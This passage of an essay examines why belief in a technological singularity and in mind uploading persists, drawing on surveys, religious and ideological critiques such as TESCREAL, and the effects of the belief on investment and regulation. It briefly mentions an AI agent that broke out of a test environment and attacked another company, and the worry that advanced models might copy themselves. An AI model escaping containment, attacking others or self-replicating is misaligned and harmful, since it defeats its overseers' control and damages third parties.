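Professional philosophers are divided over whether an upload would be the same person. In a 2009 survey of 931 of them, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that people would survive a teleporter that rebuilt them from new matter, while 31% thought they would die. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports the results of a 2020 survey with a question about uploading itself, on which 27% favoured survival and 54% favoured death. These results don't settle the question, but they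 are a reason to doubt that a perfect scan would be enough.

### Success without survival

A perfect emulation would be a major scientific achievement even if the person it came from had died. It could help researchers test treatments for brain diseases, and it might comfort the person's family. But someone who hoped to survive by uploading would do so only if the upload were conscious and were the same person. Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance that an upload would be conscious, and a 50% chance that a conscious upload would be them, should put their chance of survival at 35% even if the technology works perfectly. Those odds might appeal to a person who is about to die anyway, but a healthy person would have far more to lose.

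None of these objections counts against a singularity, because machines could design better machines without feeling anything. Seth separates intelligence from consciousness because he sees intelligence as mostly a matter of what a system can do, so a system that simulates intelligent behaviour well enough may actually be intelligent. He allows that some forms of intelligence might depend on biology, but machines could lack those and still be very good at AI research.

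Hanson's economy of copies doesn't depend on the answers either. Thousands of emulated lawyers could put human lawyers out of work even if the emulations had no experiences and the woman they were copied from had died during the scan.

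## Why does the expectation persist, and what does it do?

Since the 1950s, forecasters have repeatedly predicted human-level AI too early, and more than half of the philosophers surveyed in 2020 thought that uploading would kill the person. Yet many people still expect a singularity, and some still hope to be uploaded. Scholars have tried to explain this by studying the believers rather than the technology. Their explanations work fairly well for uploading but less well for an intelligence explosion, because the evidence for one is stronger now than when most of this research appeared.

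### Is it a religion in disguise?

The best-known explanation is that the singularity is an old religious hope in technical language. Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, compared popular books on robotics and AI with early Jewish and Christian beliefs about the end of the world and found the same three elements in both.

| Early Jewish and Christian belief | Popular books on AI |
|---|---|
| Believers feel alienated from this world | The limits of the body frustrate people |
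| A heavenly new world will arrive | Intelligent machines will inhabit a virtual world |
| People will receive purified bodies and live there | People will move their minds into machines, become cleverer, and live forever as copies |

Geraci's reading closely fits Moravec, whose patient leaves a dying body and wakes up in a better one. It fits Good much less well, because his argument doesn't require anyone to dislike or leave their body. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) applies Geraci's reading to current promises that technology will repair a broken world, lengthen life and free the mind from matter. AI companies' leaders make the first two promises but now say little about the third.

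Similarity alone doesn't show that one belief came from the other. People who are ill want to get better whatever their religion, so a doctor can promise a cure without borrowing the idea from the Gospels. The essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn offers more direct evidence in *God, Human, Animal, Machine* (2021). She read Kurzweil a few years after leaving Bible college and losing her faith, and he seemed to offer much of what she had given up. According to Fisher and Severini, she also found a possible historical link to Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit who expected human minds to converge at an "Omega Point". Teilhard's friend Julian Huxley, a biologist, popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s. Transhumanism could plausibly have descended from Teilhard's ideas, but Good's argument came from computing and theories of the brain.

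The anthropologist Beth Singler studies how people talk about AI online. One of her subjects is Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future superintelligence, otherwise benign, punishes people who did not help to create it. Singler compared this with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because they have so much to lose if God exists and they don't believe. In 2020 she also analysed posts by people who said they had been "blessed by the algorithm", for example because a social media site had shown their work to a large audience. She took these posts as a sign that people think about AI in implicitly religious ways. Many of the writers were presumably joking, though, and people can make that joke without expecting a singularity.

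In *Belief in The Singularity Is Fideistic* (2012), the AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord and two colleagues accused believers in the singularity of fideism, which means believing something on faith, without adequate argument or evidence. To believe rationally in a momentous, far-off event that nobody has seen, they argued, someone might prove it from secure premises or infer it from observations. They thought the case for a singularity did neither, but said this did not show that the singularity wouldn't happen.

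In 2012 this was a fair criticism of anyone who claimed to be certain. Kurzweil invited it by calling the singularity our "destiny" and by answering "Not yet" when a documentary maker asked whether God exists, as Fisher and Severini recount. The criticism is less fair now to people who, based on METR's measurements at Anthropic, expect AI research to keep accelerating. They may be wrong, but they are reasoning from observations. Expecting to be uploaded in the 2030s still requires a good deal of faith.

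### People who hope not to die

For *On Not Dying* (2020), the anthropologist Abou Farman spent time in communities of Americans who hope technology will make them immortal. He also studied the funeral homes, insurance companies and lawyers who help define the end of a life. He covered three routes to immortality: cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), research on slowing ageing, and AI.

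Farman found that these "immortalists" think of a person as information. According to *Can Anthropology Look to the Future?*, a review of the book in Public Books, many of them therefore don't regard a person as dead, only as "deanimated", if the frozen brain still contains that information. On this view, a computer with the same information could continue the person's life. Immortalists also point out that doctors find death hard to define, and that the legal line between life and death is partly a matter of convention.

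The expectation also gives immortalists a place in the universe. Modern science describes a universe that is billions of years old and has no purpose, which can make a life of eighty years seem pointless. Many immortalists reply that intelligence will eventually spread through the universe and turn planets into computers, and that they might live to take part.

Farman argues that secular thinkers pushed religion aside but left its questions about death and purpose unanswered. He thinks immortalists are now answering those questions in secular terms, rather than practicing religion in disguise. Public Books compares this to the legal rule that lets people become owners of empty land by occupying it for long enough.

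Research in Russia supports the view that immortalism is more than American Christianity in disguise. *The Future of Immortality* (2019), by the anthropologist Anya Bernstein, traces Russian transhumanism to Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century librarian. Fedorov wanted scientists to resurrect every generation that had ever lived, which he called the "common task". His followers became known as Cosmists. People in both countries freeze the dead, but for different reasons. Russian transhumanists are often openly spiritual, and many reject the individualism common among the Americans Farman studied.

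In *Biopolitics In Extremis*, Langford observes that Farman's book is more an analysis of secular ideas about death than an ethnography of cryonics. His immortalists appear mainly as representatives of intellectual positions, so the book is better evidence of what these ideas mean than of how strongly ordinary members believe them. Langford also asks why people should care about reviving a future self who may not be them, which is Maria's problem again. Her best point is that immortalists assume progress will continue but rarely seem to imagine that people in that advanced future might have no interest in reviving them.

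Farman and Bernstein both chose to study people who had made immortality part of their lives. Few of the thousands of AI researchers who answered Grace's survey have probably arranged to be frozen after death. Fieldwork among immortalists can't explain why many of those researchers took an intelligence explosion seriously.

### Promises that gather support

The sociology of expectations is the study of how claims about a technology's future attract money, people and policy in the present. The Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente described how a promise can turn into a requirement. Researchers promise a technology to get support. Funders and competitors accept the promise and plan around it. The researchers then have to deliver, because everyone else now expects the technology to exist.

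Moore's law was partly self-fulfilling. From the 1990s, chip companies and their suppliers published shared roadmaps that set out how small transistors should be in future years. Each company had reason to keep to the schedule because it expected the others to do so.

Expectations can't always bring about what they predict. Markram's promise of a simulated human brain helped attract hundreds of millions of euros, but his team did not build one. The chip companies were improving a process they already understood, whereas Markram's team lacked basic data about how the brain is wired.

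Simone Natale and Andrea Ballatore looked for the origins of AI's promises in *Imagining the Thinking Machine* (2020). They studied articles about AI from the 1950s to the early 1970s, drawing on the magazines *Scientific American* and *New Scientist*. They call AI a technological myth, by which they mean a story that gives a technology its place in a culture, whether or not the story is true. They found three habits that sustained it:

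- Writers described computers in terms borrowed from other fields, so that a program "thinks" or "learns".
- They treated present failures as temporary and assumed that researchers would soon overcome them.
- Supporters and critics argued constantly about what AI could do, and the arguments kept the subject in the news.

The third finding is the most surprising, because it implies that sceptics like Dreyfus helped to keep the myth alive. The second habit, treating failures as temporary, is easy to recognise in Kurzweil's scoring of his own predictions. But it isn't always a mistake, since anyone who said in 1970 that computers would eventually hold a conversation was right.

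In a 2019 article, the sociologist Vassilis Galanos examined warnings about AI made between 2014 and 2018 by people famous for other work, such as the physicist Stephen Hawking. He calls this commentary outside their own fields "expanding expertise" and argues that it helped put AI on the political agenda as a threat to humanity's existence. His study shows that fame can help an idea spread, but not that the warnings were wrong. Some of the most prominent people to give similar warnings since then, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, are AI researchers.

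Researchers have their own reasons to promise too much. Thais describes a "novelty trap", in which researchers exaggerate how fast and original their work is and play down its problems because funders expect quick returns. Private money makes this worse because companies can profit from claiming abilities their products don't have. Her example is the Chinese company Baidu, which cheated on the ImageNet test to get results it could use in marketing.

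Thais defines AI hype as any claim that lacks support from sound experiments or rigorous theory. The definition is useful, but a claim can be hype when made and still come true. Elon Musk called self-driving "almost" a solved problem in 2015, years before any company carried passengers without a driver. Thais also counted the expectation of near-term AGI as hype, calling it perhaps the most common belief about AI without a scientific basis. That judgement has held up much less well, because she based it partly on language models' poor results on tests of planning and abstract reasoning, and models have since learned to play unfamiliar games and prove new theorems.

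### Eugenics and the TESCREAL bundle

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres published the most influential ideological explanation in April 2024. They argued that seven overlapping beliefs drive the race to build AGI, and they named the group TESCREAL after the initials:

- **Transhumanism**, which seeks to lift human limits through technology.
- **Extropianism**, an optimistic form of transhumanism that looks forward to settling space and becoming new kinds of beings.
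- **Singularitarianism**, the belief that people will create superhuman intelligence fairly soon.
- **Cosmism**, in a modern version that has much in common with extropianism.
- **Rationalism**, a community around Eliezer Yudkowsky that tries to reason better.
- **Effective altruism**, a movement that uses evidence to find the most effective ways to do good.
- **Longtermism**, the view that our effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

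Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, reports that Gebru and Torres read the writings of leading figures, investigative journalism about who funds whom, and histories of eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. They argue that twentieth-century eugenicists such as Huxley, a president of Britain's Eugenics Society, developed transhumanism, and that the other six beliefs are closely tied to it. They also find the same people, visions of utopia or doom, and preoccupation with IQ in several of the groups.

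*The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's research institute DAIR, traces the values behind much AGI research to the eugenics movement, and blames those values for systems that harm marginalised people and concentrate power. It argues that companies then avoid responsibility by talking about "safety" and benefits for all humanity.

Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, extends the argument to uploading. Torres uses "digital eugenics" for the wish to replace biological people, either by uploading them or by building AI successors. Peter Thiel, whom Torres discusses at length, is a poor example because he told *The New York Times* that he would rather keep his body than become a program that simulates him. Torres says the idea of replacing humanity with AI has become "wildly popular" in Silicon Valley. The evidence includes a critic's account of AI workers he has met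 and a symposium at a San Francisco mansion on AI as humanity's "worthy successor". This evidence shows that some people hold the view, but not how many.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, written for a magazine with links to effective altruism, Ozy Brennan accepts part of the argument, agreeing that the label picks out real assumptions that people in Silicon Valley often leave unstated. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both think that AI will shape the future and that human minds aren't unique. Republicans and Democrats similarly disagree about policy but both believe in elections.

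Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the beliefs as though they held them all. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. The sociologist James Hughes and his co-author Eli Sennesh, who are sympathetic to transhumanism, add that each of these philosophies has a progressive wing that the label leaves out. Brennan also thinks much of the dispute is about facts. If AI might cause human extinction within thirty years, it deserves a great deal of attention whatever one thinks about people in the distant future, and if it can't, climate change looks more urgent.

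The criticism of the label seems right, but the paper's best argument doesn't depend on the label. Gebru and Torres point out that engineers normally test a product against a list of things it should and shouldn't do. Nobody can write such a list for a system that is supposed to do everything, so nobody can test it properly. This would be a problem even if transhumanism had no connection with eugenics.

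### Transformationalists and skeptics

Fisher and Severini try to explain the disagreement as well as the belief. In January 2025, they divided people who argue about AI's future into "transformationalists", who expect AGI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who don't. Each camp has a strong and a weak version.

| Position | Main claim | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Strong transformationalist | A transformation is inevitable | Vinge, Kurzweil |
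| Weak transformationalist | A transformation is likely | Bostrom |
| Weak skeptic | Long-range forecasting is worthwhile, but transformationalists use the wrong models | Modis |
| Strong skeptic | Forecasts that far ahead are impossible or not worth making | Boden, the economist Daron Acemoglu |

The camps disagree about whether people can build an intelligence that isn't biological and whether we would recognise it, how far ahead anyone can sensibly forecast technology, and whether innovation will speed up, stay steady or slow down. Fisher and Severini treat the pace of innovation as a race between new ideas and the bottlenecks that hold them back. Technology stagnates if bottlenecks grow faster, but if new ideas grow faster, each one makes the next easier and the result is a singularity.

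They conclude that no answer to these questions can be scientifically proven. People therefore rely on their beliefs about how history works, which makes the dispute more philosophical than technical. They quote Hinton, who attributed the differences between AI optimists and pessimists to temperament and described himself as "mildly depressed".

Their best example is Bostrom, who rejected the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil in *Superintelligence* and relied on expert surveys. But only 31% of the people contacted responded, and about 68% of respondents came from conferences that the surveys' creators had run. Attendees were probably more likely than other researchers to know and accept the older arguments. Bostrom may therefore have reintroduced the singularity writers' assumptions through the surveys.

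The measurements of 2026 weaken the general claim considerably. On the first question, machines now do intellectual work that nobody had done before, such as proving the Unique Games Conjecture. A philosopher can still deny that these machines understand anything or are conscious, but an intelligence explosion requires neither. The third question, applied to AI research, is close to asking whether r, the returns to software research, is above 1. This is an empirical quantity that economists are already trying to estimate, though researchers can't yet measure it well.

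Forecasters also rely less on long historical trends than they used to. Adams extrapolated from coal output since 1840 and Kurzweil from a century of computing, whereas Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast mainly because of about a year of data from one company. We will know before 2028 whether they were right about when superhuman AI researchers would arrive.

Fisher and Severini could reasonably reply that no one can tell from a year of data what happens next. Erdil expects full automation around 2040, more than a decade later than Lifland and colleagues expect superhuman AI researchers. Some of that gap exists because the milestones differ, but much of it probably reflects different beliefs about how often a trend continues and how quickly the rest of the economy follows. These are partly beliefs about history. Fisher and Severini's claim now looks too strong when applied to whether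 AI is speeding up AI research, but it still describes much of the argument about explosive economic growth.

Some scholars still look for the explanation in people themselves. *Waiting for the Singularity* (2026), an abstract for the American Academy of Religion's November meeting, contrasts AI's uneven abilities with the intensity of people's reactions, and attributes our ideas about AI's future less to the technology than to how we imagine ourselves. That may explain why people ask whether AI will love or replace them. But an AI agent also broke out of a test environment and attacked another company that year, which makes strong reactions less puzzling.

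### Does it matter where an idea came from?

An idea can have a strange origin and still be true. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe began as a "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest. Some physicists disliked the theory partly because it sounded like Genesis. Astronomers accepted a version of it after they detected radiation left over from the early universe.

Origins do matter when we use people's beliefs as evidence. If researchers expect a singularity because they have studied AI closely, their agreement tells us something. If they expect it because they are afraid of dying or own shares in an AI company, it tells us much less. These explanations also make different predictions:

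- If fear of death were the main cause, forecasters should tend to date human-level AI within their own lifetimes. The data on the Maes–Garreau law show no such pattern, though the law may fit forecasts of uploading.
- If money were the main cause, people at AI companies should expect faster progress than academics do. Field and his colleagues found this in their interviews, but company staff may also know more.
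- If evidence were the main cause, forecasts should change when the evidence does. Several prominent forecasters brought their dates forward after METR's November report.

Critics sometimes get the origin wrong too. Compact's *Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro* describes a paper in which Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace today's debates about AI to Vinge and the science fiction of the 1990s. Vinge was influential, but Good had described an intelligence explosion to engineers at IBM in 1959.

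Amnon Eden, a computer scientist who co-edited a 2013 collection of essays for and against the singularity, thinks critics often attack films instead of arguments. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) complains that journalists illustrate the subject with the robot from *Terminator*, in which a hostile AI hunts people down. Almost all serious writers reject that story and worry more about an AI that is indifferent to people. Hunters drove the sea mink to extinction for its fur, without bearing it any ill will, and a superintelligence might similarly harm people while pursuing some other goal.

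According to Eden, every careful account of the singularity combines superintelligence, acceleration, and a break in history beyond which we can't see. He also thinks much of the confusion comes from using "singularity" for two events, one in which machines surpass us and one in which people use technology to become superintelligent themselves. This helps explain why some people treat the singularity as a catastrophe and others as a kind of salvation.

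Eden's defence is convincing for films, but less effective against Geraci, who wrote about popular science books by people who meant what they said. Eden also claims that experts largely agree on when human-level AI will arrive, which was not true in 2016. The forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala collected commonly differed by fifty years.

### Money and competition

According to figures Thais cites, private investment in AI reached about $93.5 billion in 2022, 18 times as much as in 2013. These figures don't show how much of the growth came from the expectation of a singularity, since most investors could simply have hoped to make money from better advertising, software or medical tools.

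Gebru and Torres name billionaires such as Musk, Thiel and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz as supporters of TESCREAL ideas. Jaiswal reports their claim that these billionaires have given tens of billions of dollars to TESCREAL causes. But effective altruists also pay for malaria nets and vaccines, so the total doesn't measure spending on AGI.

Contracts are better evidence, because companies negotiate them carefully. OpenAI warned investors in its for-profit arm to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", since nobody could know what role money would play after AGI. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft evidently took the possibility of AGI seriously enough to agree that a panel of independent experts would have to confirm any claim by OpenAI to have built it. Some of Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had done so.

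The expectation has also led people to found competing AI companies. In a May 2015 email to Musk, which became public through a lawsuit, Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They helped to found OpenAI that December. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, similarly explains its existence by arguing that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who care about safety should be among the leaders.

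This is the competitive pressure that Vinge described in 1993. Fisher and Severini go further and argue that if AGI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was. The emails support the first step of this argument, since a belief in inevitability helped persuade two people to start a new laboratory. Nobody has measured how much sooner AGI will arrive as a result. Without OpenAI, Google might have moved more slowly, or another company might have taken OpenAI's place.

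Warnings can fail to slow the race even when competitors sign them. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Musk signed it, but the leading companies did not pause, and he announced xAI that July.

### Safety research and regulation

The idea of an intelligence explosion has produced an area of safety research. Good's condition that the machine must be "docile enough" became the main subject of Yudkowsky's institute, and Musk's $10 million grant in 2015 helped spread this work to universities. Companies have since written rules based on the idea, such as the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's staff probably would not have spent 11 weeks measuring that acceleration if nobody had taken an explosion seriously.

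Critics say this attention is harmful. Gebru and Torres argue that companies talk about future extinction to avoid responsibility for present harms such as biased systems and exploited workers. The writer Adam Becker, quoted by Religion News Service, argues that predictions of doom serve the same interests as predictions of paradise, because both make AI sound immensely powerful.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this criticism in experiments published in 2025. They showed news headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence against the claim that talk of extinction distracts the public. The experiments didn't test whether it distracts politicians or funders, who have limited time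 and budgets.

There is clear evidence that the expectation affects politics. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Hinton, Altman and Hassabis. Less than two weeks later, the United Nations secretary-general, António Guterres, cited the developers' warnings, said "We must take those warnings seriously," and proposed steps towards governing AI internationally. Fisher and Severini use this case to show how an idea gains authority, because Guterres presented the warning as the view of experts in general when experts were deeply divided.

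They want governments to consult historians, philosophers and political theorists as well as engineers. They also blame universities, where scholars in these fields have tended to dismiss questions about technology's long-term future and leave them to the industry. Galanos's research suggests caution, because outsiders can gain influence through fame rather than knowledge of the subject. But a historian who questions an extrapolation from a century of data is at least working within their own field.

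The idea of a self-improvement loop also appears in European law. The introduction to the European Union's AI Act of 2024 lists possible dangers from the most capable general-purpose models, including that they might copy themselves or train other models. That passage imposes no duties by itself, but the Act requires developers to assess and reduce the risks from such models.
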